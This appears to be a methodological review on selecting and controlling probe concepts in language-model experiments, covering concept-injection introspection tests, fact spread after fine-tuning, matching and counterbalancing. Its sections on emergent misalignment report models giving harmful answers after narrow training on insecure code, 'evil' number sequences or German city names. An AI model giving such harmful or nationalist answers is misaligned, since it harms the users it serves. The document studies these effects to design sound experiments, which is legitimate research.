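Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, collected the figures needed for the full correction. They injected a vector for one of nine concepts into an early part of a conversation with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, removed it, and then asked the model to pick the concept from a numbered list in shuffled order. They measured the probability of each list number at layer 62 of 64, so the rates below are average probabilities rather than counts of written answers.

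Their own measure, lift, divides *H* by the average rate at which the model names the concept across all nine injections. That average includes the trials in which the concept really was injected, so lift can never exceed nine, however rarely the model names the concept by mistake. *F* can be recovered from the published figures:

*F*(*c*) = (9 × average rate − *H*(*c*)) ÷ 8

For "love", this gives (9 × 4.83% − 38.87%) ÷ 8, or about 0.6%. The same calculation for all nine concepts gives the last two columns:

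| Concept | Named when injected (*H*) | Average over all nine injections | Lift | Named when another is injected (*F*) | Corrected rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% | 2.3 | 35.9% | 63.8 |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% | 3.0 | 24.1% | 71.5 |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% | 8.1 | 0.6% | 38.3 |
| Music | 11.8% | 6.3% | 1.9 | 5.6% | 6.2 |
| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% | 6.6 | 0.5% | 9.7 |
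| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% | 0.6 | 11.3% | −5.4 |
| Creativity | 4.2% | 1.2% | 3.4 | 0.9% | 3.4 |
| Cats | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2.1 | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.0 | 0.2% | 0.0 |

After correcting for guessing, truth is the concept that the model identifies best. Programming has the highest uncorrected score, but the model also chose it more than a third of the time when a different concept was injected, perhaps because this version of Qwen was built for writing code. The model was less likely to answer "death" when death was injected than when other concepts were, which isn't apparent from the raw figure of 5.9%.

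Ratios and differences rank the concepts differently, as they did for the dog and the otter in the earlier invented example. The model was about 68 times as likely to name love when love was injected as when another concept was, compared with about 2.8 times for programming. The ratio is better for judging how much evidence a correct name provides, and the difference is better for judging how often injection changes the answer. Ratios become unreliable at very low rates. For example, the lift of 2.1 for cats reflects a change of only about a fifth of a percentage point.

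The same correction works when the model can answer with any word, although *F* will be tiny for most concepts and large for the few that the model names by default. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues ran a pooled version of this check by scoring each of Gemma-3-27B's answers against an unrelated concept from their list. None of the 150 answers matched, so lucky guesses can't explain the model's average success. A pooled check could still miss a single default concept, so it helps to calculate *F* for each one.

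Correcting for guesses doesn't show that the model noticed the concept, since steering alone makes a concept's name more likely. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues therefore repeated the injections with a neutral prompt that never mentioned injected thoughts and asked for the first word that came to mind. Gemma-3-27B gave the exact concept in 3.3% of these trials, compared with 31.3% when asked about injected thoughts. Qwen3-VL-8B showed the reverse, naming the concept in 8.7% of trials with the neutral prompt but only 3.3% when asked about injected thoughts. It claimed to detect 61.3% of injections, so reporting only its detection rate would have been misleading about what it could identify.

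The neutral prompt also has default answers, and a strong default could hide the effect of steering. Testing several neutral prompts would be safer, given how much the wording changed the probability of "apple". The model's best result on those prompts could then be compared with its result on the injection question.

### Does detection depend on the concept's content?

Lederman and Mahowald argue that the model first detects that something is unusual without identifying what it is. In their account, it names the right concept only because steering continues to push its output toward that concept, and otherwise it names something like "apple".

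To test this account, they replaced the model's "Ok." before the question with the name of the concept, such as "Bread." This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points but its detection rate by at most 11.4. In another experiment, they stopped the injection just before Qwen began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but mentions of the concept fell sharply at the middle and later layers. Correct names also came later in the answer than wrong guesses, after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer, compared with about 12.

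This is good evidence that detecting and naming are partly separate. The wrong guesses are weaker evidence than they seem, because the grading instructions reserved the label "wrong" for answers with no connection to the injected concept, so those answers were bound to look unrelated. A model that received "bread" and answered "cake" would have been marked correct. The large number of "apple" answers still shows a strong default, but it doesn't rule out that the model can sometimes identify roughly what kind of concept it received.

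Macar and colleagues also found that detection and naming rely on largely separate mechanisms, in different layers of Gemma-3-27B. Some of the internal features that contribute to detection respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms when the injected concept is granite, and detection rates range from 0% to 100% across concepts. This variation shows that the detector is more sensitive to some vectors than to others, but it doesn't establish whether the model has any information about their meaning when it answers "yes".

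Pearson-Vogel and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for such information. Knowing which of the nine concepts the model chose reduces the uncertainty about which one they injected by 1.05 bits, out of a possible 3.17. Across 24 versions of the prompt, detection and identification tended to improve together, with a correlation of 0.68, but they found no significant correlation in two larger models. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can have lasting effects on a model without the model recognizing them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out with their method.

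Programming, truth and love account for more than nine-tenths of the total corrected rate in the table, so a list without them would have suggested that the model had almost no information about content. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that their nine hand-picked concepts are not a systematic sample. The 821 nouns are a much better sample, but with lenient grading they can't reveal partial knowledge. A stronger test would combine a large list with groups of related concepts. If the model answers "cake" more often after "bread" than after "satellites", it has some information about content even when it gives the wrong name.

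Researchers also dispute what the model detects. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials with no injection, in which an instruction told the model to be obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these instructions as injections, and couldn't reliably tell the two apart even when given a different answer option for each. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be responding to anything unusual. Detection rates in the study also varied considerably between concepts, so a fair comparison of instructions and injections has to use the same concepts for both.

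Some models may be unable to do the task with any concept. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asked each model whether anything had changed. The models did no better than chance at distinguishing real changes from sham trials, in which Ferrara changed nothing. For two of the models, a simple classifier reading the activations could distinguish real changes from sham trials with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. If every candidate concept fails in a small model, the cause is more likely to be the model than the list of words.

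### Selecting the words

Finding the model's default guesses requires a pilot with injections, since the "apple" guesses rarely appeared without them. The experimenter can inject a few dozen concepts that won't appear in the main experiment, use the main experiment's exact prompt wording, and count how often the model gives each name. The most frequent names should not serve as targets. If the scoring accepts related answers, closely related concepts are unsuitable too, such as bananas and lemons for a model that defaults to "apple". Scoring exact matches separately makes it easier to see whether any remaining defaults have inflated the result.

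As in trait-transfer experiments, estimating the general rate requires a random sample from a defined list, without excluding words that the pilot suggests the model will miss. A study of the mechanism can be limited to easily detected words if it reports how many words were rejected.

An experimenter who only needs to study detection can ask for the position of the injection instead of the concept's name, as Zou and colleagues did. However, models can also have default answers about position. Zou and colleagues chose the text at the ten positions so that the model had no strong preference among them before any injection. Even so, when they labeled the positions with digits in random order, Llama-3.1-8B reported a position in about 87% of the trials with no injection.

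## Choosing facts and content for fine-tuning experiments

Fine-tuning introduces a concept through text that has its own associations, whereas steering and injection experiments add the concept alone. A model may give "vermilion" a high probability in a sentence about pigments and almost none in a sentence about joy. The less expected the word is in its sentence, the further it tends to spread to other contexts after training. The text may also be associated with a period or a type of person, which can change the model's answers on unrelated subjects.

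### Measuring how far a fact spreads

Sun and colleagues used 1,320 short texts, generated with Gemini 1.5 Pro, to find out which new facts spread. Each text contains one of 12 keywords from four themes: colors (mauve, vermilion, purple), places (Guatemala, Tajikistan, Canada), jobs (nutritionist, electrician, teacher) and foods (ramen, haggis, spaghetti). Each keyword has 110 texts, ten in each of 11 categories that range from true statements through exaggerations and falsehoods to randomly shuffled words.

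They trained a fresh copy of the model on each text. While the model learned from ordinary material in batches of eight examples, the text replaced one example in 20 to 40 consecutive batches. In symbols, the memorization and priming scores for a keyword *k* are:

memorization score = P after(*k* | *c*) ÷ P before(*k* | *c*)

priming score = average over *t* of [P after(*k* | *t*) ÷ P before(*k* | *t*)]

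Here *c* is the text before the keyword, and each *t* is a test prompt on the same theme, such as one about the color of sand.

Sun and colleagues correlated the logarithm of the priming score with eight properties measurable before training, including the text's length and how well the model predicted the text as a whole. The keyword's probability in its text had the strongest average correlation, with less probable keywords spreading more. Three presentations of a text, 20 batches apart, were enough to produce this correlation. The threshold near one in a thousand, above which keywords hardly spread, appeared in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. These are older models, so the threshold is a rough guide for newer ones.

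To test whether low probability causes the spread, Sun and colleagues rewrote the four texts that had spread most for each keyword, 48 in all, so that related words lead up to the keyword. In one original text, ripe bananas are vermilion, and the rewritten version first describes them as bright red-orange. The priming score fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, while the models still learned the original text. Some of the fall could be chance, because the texts were the most extreme ones to begin with, but plain rewording of the same texts reduced the score less. But the rewriting also gives the model information about what vermilion looks like, which might make it less likely to use the word for sand. The experiment is good evidence that the wording around a keyword affects its spread, but it doesn't completely isolate the effect of probability.

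Nobody has explained the mechanism. A surprising text requires a larger change in the model, so greater spread might be a by-product of greater learning. In the first few training steps, the scores for learning and spread rose together in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma.

An earlier study by the same group, *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (Sun, Miller and colleagues, 2024), compared five false facts with mundane and randomly shuffled versions that used the same keywords. The models remembered the false facts for more than 10,000 training steps after last seeing them, and forgot the other versions much sooner. The false facts also spread most into unrelated answers. For example, after learning that mammals appeared 79 million years ago, a model gave "79" for their running speed. Keywords from the shuffled texts spread significantly less, though they are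 presumably also hard to predict. Low probability therefore seems to matter mainly in text that makes sense, and an experimenter can't maximize spread just by training on nonsense.

### The vermilion example in numbers

The following example uses invented numbers to compare two texts that both end in "vermilion". One says that people associate joy with the color, and the other describes the red pigment that painters made from the mineral cinnabar.

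| Invented probabilities of "vermilion" | Before training | After the joy text | After the pigment text |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end of the joy text | 0.005% | 60% | – |
| At the end of the pigment text | 30% | – | 90% |
| "The color of sand is" | 0.001% | 0.4% | 0.0012% |
| "The color of polluted water is" | 0.002% | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| "The color of human skin is" | 0.001% | 0.04% | 0.0014% |
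| Memorization score | | 12,000 | 3 |
| Priming score | | 180 | 1.2 |

The priming score for the joy text is 180, the average of 400, 100 and 40. On each test prompt, the word starts from the same probability in both cases, so the difference between 180 and 1.2 comes entirely from the texts.

Even after the joy text, the average probability of "vermilion" on the test prompts is only about 0.2%, so the model would rarely write it. The sand prompt also accounts for about three-quarters of the total. A single prompt with a tiny starting probability can dominate the average, so it is worth reporting the ratio for each prompt.

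The memorization score has a built-in limit, because no probability can exceed 100%:

highest possible memorization score = 1 ÷ P before(*k* | *c*)

The joy text could score up to 20,000 and the pigment text only 3.3, although the model ends up more certain of the keyword in the pigment text. Experimenters comparing how well a model learned different facts should therefore also report the final probabilities.

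### Overall baseline and probability in a sentence

A concept's overall baseline and its probability in a particular sentence are different quantities. The first is an average over all the contexts in which the concept could appear:

overall probability of *k* = sum over contexts of [frequency of the context × P(*k* | context)]

A common word can be very unlikely in a given sentence, and a rare word can be almost certain:

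| | Expected in its sentence | Unexpected in its sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Common word | A popular kind of pasta is spaghetti | A cuisine known for turmeric curries is spaghetti |
| Rarer word | Dushanbe is the capital of Tajikistan | The sculptor of the gray statue came from Tajikistan |

Evidence from Sun and colleagues suggests that the sentences in the right-hand column are the greater concern. Although "spaghetti" is a more familiar word than "Tajikistan", it is more likely to spread when used as the name of a curry-based cuisine than "Tajikistan" is when used as the answer to a geography question.

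Their design separates the two quantities well. All 110 texts for "vermilion" share the same keyword and test prompts, so the word's overall rarity can't explain why some cause more spread than others. Comparisons between keywords are less reliable, because the priming score is a ratio and tends to be higher for words that start from a low probability, as with the otter and the dog.

A concept with few links to its context is therefore not a neutral choice. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a common or a rare animal spreads more easily, and trains one model on "The best guide animal for blind people is the dog" and another on the same sentence about the otter. The otter will probably spread further, but this may be because the sentence about otters is absurd. A fair comparison needs a different sentence for each animal, chosen so that the two names are about equally probable in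 their own sentences. The experimenter can measure these probabilities in the untreated model the same way as a baseline rate, using the training text as the prompt.

The relation a fact expresses also matters. A model represents a relation, such as the one between a country and its capital, linearly if one linear function converts the model's representation of each country into its representation of that country's capital. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) reports that, across 17 relations in eight small models, how linear a relation was before fine-tuning correlated with how well it generalized afterwards (0.83 to 0.94). An experiment that compares a fact about a capital with a fact about a profession may therefore be comparing two relations rather than two concepts. Using the same relation for every fact avoids this problem.

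### Narrow training with broad effects

A keyword is easy to track because the experimenter knows which word to look for. Some fine-tuning data instead changes a model's general manner or values. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave harmful answers to ordinary questions after training only on insecure code, a result known as emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) applies the term only if both the question and the harmful content of the answer lie outside the training domain and the change is not just a loss of ability.

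In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Owain Evans describes a version of the experiment that uses numbers instead of code. A model instructed to be evil wrote sequences of somewhat random numbers, and another model trained on them without seeing the instruction. The sequences included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The trained model also gave misaligned answers when the test questions had a format similar to the training data.

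The loaded numbers are the obvious explanation, but the sequences came from a model with a trait, so they might also have carried it through patterns unrelated to meaning, as in trait-transfer experiments. An experimenter could test this by replacing 666 and 911 with equally common numbers that have no such associations. If the effect disappeared, the associations would be the likely cause. The experimenter could also run the reverse test by inserting the loaded numbers at the same rate into sequences from an ordinary model.

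Other data has no harmful content. Betley and colleagues later trained GPT-4.1 on 208 bird names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer used, and the model began to answer general questions like someone living in the nineteenth century. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a model trained only to match numbers with German names of cities, such as 91 with "Danzig", the German name for Gdańsk. The model then brought up German nationalism and the imperial and Nazi periods unprompted, although no training example mentioned them.

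In each case, the probe concept is a list whose items share an association that the experimenter may miss when looking at them one at a time. For example, "Danzig" alone could come from a history quiz, but a long list of such names suggests a point of view.

Experimenters are poor judges of these associations. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, asked machine-learning researchers to predict which behavior a dataset would cause. Across 64 datasets, the researchers were right in 63% of trials and a leading language model in 86%, where guessing would give 50%. Asking a strong model what side effects a dataset might have is therefore worthwhile, but its prediction can't replace a control.

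### Replacing loaded content with neutral content

The best control changes the suspected association and nothing else. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, used three alternatives to the archaic bird names, and each holds something different constant:

| List | Distinct names | What it shares with the archaic list |
|---|---|---|
| Names from Audubon's book that are still in use | 168 | Source and period |
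| Modern names of the same birds | 179 | Species |
| Other modern bird names | 208 | Only the subject of birds |

The second list is the closest match for testing whether old names cause the nineteenth-century persona, because the birds stay the same. It still needed checking, because four archaic names had no modern equivalent, one entry paired a name with itself, and five others gave the wrong species.

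None of the lists controls for every other difference. Archaic names are probably less expected as answers than modern ones, so the archaic list may differ in surprise as well as age. Rare but current bird names, chosen to be about as improbable as the archaic ones, would help separate the effects of age and surprise.

A matched control is also of little use if the loaded content has no effect. Betley and colleagues found a much weaker persona in open models than in GPT-4.1. When Clarke and colleagues trained two small open models on 5,000 examples of either archaic or current names alone, at most 4.9% of answers showed the persona. A researcher who used only those models might conclude that old bird names are harmless. The control model should also be trained separately on the neutral names, because mixing them into the archaic data made the persona much more common in some contexts.

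The German cities experiment has a less informative control, a model trained on 3,300 ordinary instructions and answers. It shows that fine-tuning in general doesn't produce nationalism, but its training data differs from the city data in almost every respect. A closer control would pair the same numbers with the cities' present names, such as "Gdańsk".

Woodruff's *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* matched the content more closely. Woodruff fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers expressing unpopular tastes in music, architecture and other arts, and the model then gave misaligned answers to 15.9% of the standard questions. A control model trained on popular tastes, expressed in the same contexts and with the same force, gave notably fewer. The difference persisted when Woodruff made the answers longer or the preferences milder, so neither brevity nor bluntness explains it.

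But unpopular tastes are also less expected answers, so surprise could again explain the effect. A reader of Woodruff's post suggested explicitly asking the model for something it likes that many people don't, so that an unpopular answer would fit the question. If training on these examples had the same effect, the cause would more likely be the content, and if the effect vanished, it would more likely be the mismatch between question and answer.

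For datasets of harmful answers, the usual control keeps the questions and replaces the answers with good ones. Domingues and colleagues used this control for 12 of their 13 datasets, with the same training settings and random seed. The control models showed almost no increase in misaligned behavior across eight open models, so the questions alone can't explain the effect. But the researchers trained each model only once per dataset, so small differences between datasets could be due to chance.

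*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) extends this design to 24 datasets that combine three domains, four tasks, and aligned or misaligned answers. An experimenter can use such a grid to tell whether an effect comes from the domain, the task, or the answers, which is impossible with only one loaded dataset and one neutral one.

Good and bad answers can still differ in form, such as length. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models to be misaligned and then aligned again. The models seemed to recover very quickly, but this effect largely disappeared once the responses in the two datasets were of similar length.

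In an even closer match from the original code experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but presented it as educational. This removed most of the effect, so the code's content alone can't be responsible. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) warns that even this control is not always clean, so it is safer to measure a control's effect than to assume it is zero. According to *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, Qwen3-4B appeared misaligned after training on several benign datasets, partly because the standard scoring counted responses that didn't fit the definition.

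A matched control is also a better baseline than the untreated model because narrow training itself changes a model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training on any narrow subject leaves strong biases in a model's activations, from which researchers can work out what the subject was. A model trained on modern bird names will therefore also differ from the untreated model, so only comparing it with the model trained on archaic bird names can show what the archaic names add.

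### Content for testing memory

In a memory experiment, the fact should be one the model can't guess before training, and about as surprising as the facts the conclusion will apply to. A plausible fictional fact, such as the birthplace of an invented scientist, is a better choice than a bizarre falsehood. Nobody could mistake a bizarre falsehood for existing knowledge, but the 2024 study found that such falsehoods last unusually long, so using them would overstate how well a model retains ordinary news. The experimenter should teach the fact in several phrasings and test it in others, to distinguish remembering a fact from repeating a sentence.

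### Content for testing spread

A study of spread needs to vary how probable the keyword is in its sentence, which a memory study holds constant. The experimenter can place each keyword in several sentences, some where its probability is well below one in a thousand and some where it is well above, and include both common and rare keywords. The test prompts should cover both the training sentence's theme and unrelated themes, but shouldn't resemble the sentence itself.

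Putting the text in the prompt is a poor pilot for training on it. It takes much less compute, but Sun and colleagues found a much weaker link between probability and spread when they did this. Training on two facts at once is a more promising shortcut. When they paired texts from different themes, each keyword spread as much as it did alone. This was only an initial test with two facts, and facts on the same theme might interfere with each other.

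Based on the same results, an experimenter who wants to teach a model something without side effects can take the opposite approach and choose a sentence in which the keyword is reasonably likely, or lead up to an unlikely keyword through related words.

### Content for testing a change of persona

A persona experiment depends on an association, so the experimenter wants content that carries the association and a closely matched neutral version. Several lists of associated content are better than one. If outdated names for birds, cities and tools all make a model sound Victorian, the age of the names is a more convincing explanation than anything peculiar to birds.

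The test questions need as much thought as the training content. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close each test question was to the training data in the untrained model's representations. Closer questions tended to get more harmful answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They conclude that the effect differs fundamentally from a change of persona. An experimenter who wants to show a change of persona should therefore include questions at many distances from the training data. If a model trained on old bird names sounds Victorian when it discusses wildlife but not medicine, similarity to the training data is the simpler explanation. The loaded and neutral lists should also be about equally close to the questions. Otherwise, the more distant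 list may seem harmless only because of its distance.

Differences in how well a model learns each list can mislead in the same way. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) finds that how often a persona appears outside the training domain can be predicted from how often it appears inside it, and that this relationship is roughly the same in five models. If one list produces a stronger persona than another on unrelated questions, the model may have learned the first list better. Comparing the lists at a point in training where both produce the same rate inside their own domains would rule out this explanation.

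Every condition should also start from the same version of the model. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), some models were first trained to respond in their normal manner under a role prompt, such as one for a playful mentor. In all nine conditions, behavior they later learned under that prompt spread more widely beyond it than it did in models without the earlier training. A control with a different training history could therefore differ from the loaded condition even if the content had no effect.

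Finally, the model must be capable of showing the effect. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which covers 12 models, those with more than 200 billion parameters consistently became misaligned and those with fewer than 70 billion did not. Smaller models can still show the effect, since Woodruff's unpopular tastes also caused misalignment in a model with 32 billion. But if a list has no effect in a small model, the experimenter should try a dataset with a known effect on that model before drawing conclusions about the list. If that dataset also has no effect, the first result is little evidence about the list.

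## Matching concepts, setting controls and deciding how many to test

Often more concepts pass screening than an experiment can use. Picking among them by hand lets the experimenter's expectations influence the result, and testing only one makes the result depend on that concept's peculiarities. Matching, random selection and rotation reduce these problems, but experimenters can only find out whether a result holds for more than one concept by testing several.

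### Building a matched set

Matching is useful for properties that could change the outcome. In a favorite-animal experiment, these include the baseline rate, the number of tokens in the name and how strongly the model responds to steering towards the animal. Every added property shrinks the pool of possible matches, so a human rating such as concreteness is worth including only if there is some reason to think it affects the model's answers. Suppose there are 60 animals, and a typical animal is similar to a third of the others on any one property. After matching on three unrelated properties, it has only about two possible partners left.

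The experimenter then sets a tolerance for each property. Token counts can be matched exactly. Baseline rates are better compared as ratios, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% matters more than a rise from 5.1% to 5.6%. The code in *Item-Wise and Distribution-Wise Matching* (2020) sets tolerances for photographs, requesting 50 pairs of one female and one male face in which the two faces differ by at most one year in age and half a unit in width.

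This is item-wise matching, in which every item has its own counterpart. Distribution-wise matching only makes the lists similar as wholes. *designing stimuli*, a set of slides on the subject, points out that item-wise matching makes the lists similar as wholes too. The reverse doesn't hold. Three animals with baseline rates of 0.1%, 0.1% and 2.8% have the same average as three animals at 1%, yet none of them has a close counterpart. Item-wise matching is therefore safer for small sets. To compare two kinds of concept, such as pets and wild animals, an experimenter can proceed as follows:

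1. List every concept of each kind that meets the fixed requirements, such as a single-token name.
2. Pick a concept of the first kind at random.
3. Find all concepts of the second kind that are within every tolerance, and pick one of them at random. If there are none, set the first concept aside.
4. Record the pair, remove both concepts from the lists, and repeat until there are enough pairs.

If all the concepts have to resemble one another, a computer can search for whole sets instead. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose six animals from 40, which is few enough to check them all. The program can then discard the sets whose members differ by more than a chosen tolerance and draw one of the rest at random. Larger problems need special software. *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* (Liben-Nowell, Strand and colleagues, 2019) describes several programs, including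 MATCH, which searches for pairs, and SOS, which starts from a random selection and swaps items until the lists match.

The random picks matter because researchers' intuitions about their material can bias what they choose. In 2000 the psychologist Kenneth Forster showed experienced researchers pairs of equally common words and asked them to guess which one people would recognize faster. They did better than chance. A researcher with this ability could fill one list with easy words without meaning to, and the lists would still match on every measured property. Someone who has spent months sampling answers from a language model probably has similar intuitions about which animals it names as favorites.

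Liben-Nowell and colleagues showed that closely matched word lists can still produce opposite results. They used data on how accurately 94 people recognized 1,081 spoken words against background noise. For each of three properties, such as word frequency, they looked for 50 words with low values and 50 with high values, matching the two lists on any control properties to within a twentieth of a standard deviation on average. Because they already knew how accurately each word had been recognized, they could find one pair of lists in which the property seemed to help recognition a great deal and another in which the same property seemed to hurt it.

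The experimenter should fix the list of concepts before seeing any results from the main experiment, and record the candidates, their measurements, the tolerances and the seed of the random draw. It also helps to draw a few reserve concepts in order. If a teacher model then fails to adopt its trait, the next reserve replaces that concept and the experimenter doesn't have to choose.

### Checking the match

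Researchers often compare the finished lists with a significance test and call them matched if the difference is not significant. Sassenhagen and Alday (2016), in *A common misapplication of statistical inference*, examined 86 articles in *Brain & Language* that reported measured properties of their stimuli or participants. In 58, researchers ran significance tests on these properties, and in 47 they treated a non-significant result as evidence of a match.

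Sassenhagen and Alday object that such a test checks whether the larger sets of words from which the lists were drawn differ on average, although only the words on the lists can affect the experiment. The test also can't show whether the property influences the outcome.

The result also depends heavily on the length of the lists. With six concepts on each list, the averages can differ by almost 1.3 standard deviations before a standard *t*-test becomes significant at the 5% level. If each standard deviation of baseline adds four percentage points to the outcome, lists that pass the test could still produce a false effect of about five points. With 500 concepts on each list, a difference of one-eighth of a standard deviation would fail the test, although it would change the outcome by only half a point.

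Sassenhagen and Alday recommend reporting the averages, the spread and the size of the difference in standard deviations instead of testing, then including the remaining differences as covariates in the final analysis. This is good advice for large sets of concepts. With only five concepts, estimating an average and the effects of three covariates leaves one degree of freedom, which is too little to judge the error. Small experiments therefore have to control these differences mostly by choosing closely matched concepts.

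*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) illustrates how a careful match can still miss something. The study tested whether 21 open models could report their own preferences between words. Each of 4,000 items paired a text's original last word with a replacement of the same frequency, or the closest available. One text, in which van Gogh declared his love and proposed, could end with either "marriage" or "fielder". Without the frequency match, a model might have preferred one word because it was more common.

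Song and colleagues matched replacement words to the originals by lemma frequency, which counts all the forms of a word together, so "savours" has the same value as "savour". In the items made of random words, the frequencies of the exact forms still differed, averaging 4.71 on a logarithmic scale for the original words and 5.31 for the replacements. Song and colleagues think this is why the models gave the replacements slightly higher probabilities. Frequency matching also ignored grammar, so one item had "base" and "untrained" as possible endings for "use olive oil as their", though only "base" is grammatical there.

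Experimenters should match probe concepts using the exact strings that the model will read or write. The model's probability for each string, measured on the experiment's prompts, is usually a better property to match than the string's frequency in a collection of texts.

### Rotation

Some differences will remain in any matched set, and rotation can cancel many of them. In rotation, which psychologists call counterbalancing, each concept serves as the target in one condition and as a comparison concept in the others. In this example, one model trains on data from a teacher that loves dogs and another on data from a teacher that loves otters:

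| Invented numbers | Names the dog | Names the otter |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on dog data | 30% | 1% |
| Model trained on otter data | 20% | 4% |

The target leads the other animal by 29 percentage points in the first model and trails it by 16 in the second, so its average lead is 6.5 points. The changes in each column also average 6.5 points, since dog data adds ten points to the dog and otter data adds three to the otter.

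The dog's popularity cancels out because it increases the target's lead in one model by exactly as much as it reduces the lead in the other. In symbols, the rate at which a model trained on data for concept *j* names concept *i* is

rate(*i*, *j*) = *a*(*i*) + *b*(*j*) + *e*(*i*) if *i* is the target

Here *a* is the concept's fixed advantage, *b* is any effect of the training that is the same for all the concepts, and *e* is the effect of having that concept as the target. In the average lead, every *a* and *b* appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving only

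average lead = [*e*(dog) + *e*(otter)] ÷ 2

The fixed advantage includes anything that leads a model to name the dog more often in both conditions, such as a short name or a favorable place in a list, even if nobody has measured it. Rotation also takes little extra work when the experiment already has several targets, because each model trained on otter data can serve as a comparison for the dog. The experimenter only has to record how often each model names each animal.

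#### What rotation leaves in place

Rotation can't make concepts respond equally. The 6.5-point average in the example combines responses of ten points and three, and a third animal might have responded in the opposite direction. Chang and Lane (2016), in *Generalizing across stimuli as well as subjects*, illustrate the problem with invented ratings of ice cream and cake in the same three flavors. In one set of ratings, ice cream scores higher than cake by 3.0, 3.3 and 1.7 points. In another, cake scores 1.3 points higher in the first flavor, and ice cream scores 3.0 and 6.3 points higher in the others. Ice cream's average advantage is 2.7 points in both sets.

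A test that ignores the differences between flavors gives *p* = 0.001 for both sets. A test that treats the flavors as a sample gives 0.019 for the first set and 0.18 for the second. Using the same flavors for both foods meant that neither had the advantage of tastier flavors, but the second set still provides little reason to expect ice cream to win in a fourth flavor.

In *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (1999), Raaijmakers and colleagues argued that matching or counterbalancing often makes a separate item analysis unnecessary. According to Chang and Lane, some readers took this to mean that results from counterbalanced experiments automatically generalize to other items. In 2003 Raaijmakers called the claim that such designs need no item analysis "absolutely untrue", because counterbalancing deals with poor matching but doesn't show that the results generalize.

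Related concepts can also hide part of an effect. If wolf data raises the wolf's score by ten points and the fox's by eight, and fox data raises the fox's by ten and the wolf's by eight, the animal in the training data leads the other by only two points on average. A control student would show that both scores rose. It is also better to rotate concepts that are unlikely to affect one another and to measure related ones separately.

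Rotation also doesn't help when the concept's meaning implies the outcome, as the wolf's does in a study of hostility. The association affects the result whenever the wolf is the target, and averaging the wolf's results with the otter's only halves the error. Random control vectors in steering experiments don't correct for this either, because they carry none of the wolf's associations. The experimenter has to exclude the wolf or show that the effect also occurs with animals not associated with hostility.

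### Why concepts are a sample

Researchers who train models to prefer five animals usually want to learn about animal preferences in general. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark argued that language researchers were generalizing in this way without justification. They tested a few words on many people, and their statistical tests accounted for differences between people but not between words. Chang and Lane explain that with such tests, the chance of a false positive approaches 100% as the number of people grows.

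The same thing happens when an experimenter adds training runs. Suppose someone compares the dragon with the eagle to test whether mythical animals transfer better than real ones, when in fact the two kinds don't differ in general. Transfer varies between animals with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and between runs on the same animal with a standard deviation of 5. With five runs on each animal, a *t*-test on the runs has about an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. With 50 runs on each, the chance is about 94%. The test correctly detects a difference between the dragon and the eagle, but the experimenter would wrongly attribute it to myth.

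Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny extended Clark's argument to social psychology in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012). In a typical experiment, participants respond to photographs of particular people, and the researchers draw conclusions about the groups those people belong to. The paper proposes a mixed model, which estimates variation between participants and between stimuli at the same time. Experiments on concepts often allow a simpler analysis. If every concept has the same number of runs, the experimenter can average each concept's runs and do an ordinary *t*-test on the averages.

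Wells and Windschitl emphasize in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* that testing too few stimuli can also lead researchers to misidentify the cause of an effect. If the only mythical animal tested is a dragon, its effect could be due to its being mythical, its size, its danger or its fire. Adding the unicorn and the phoenix would make some of these explanations less plausible.

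Repeating an experiment with the same stimuli doesn't solve either problem. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* (2015) gives the example of research on the "risky shift", the supposed tendency of groups to take greater risks than individuals. Almost all of it used one set of stimuli, which later turned out to be highly unrepresentative. A replication can instead use new stimuli or combine new ones with the originals. Van der Weijden and colleagues kept the original ten animals in their trait-transfer replication, so it is weaker evidence about animals in general than about those ten.

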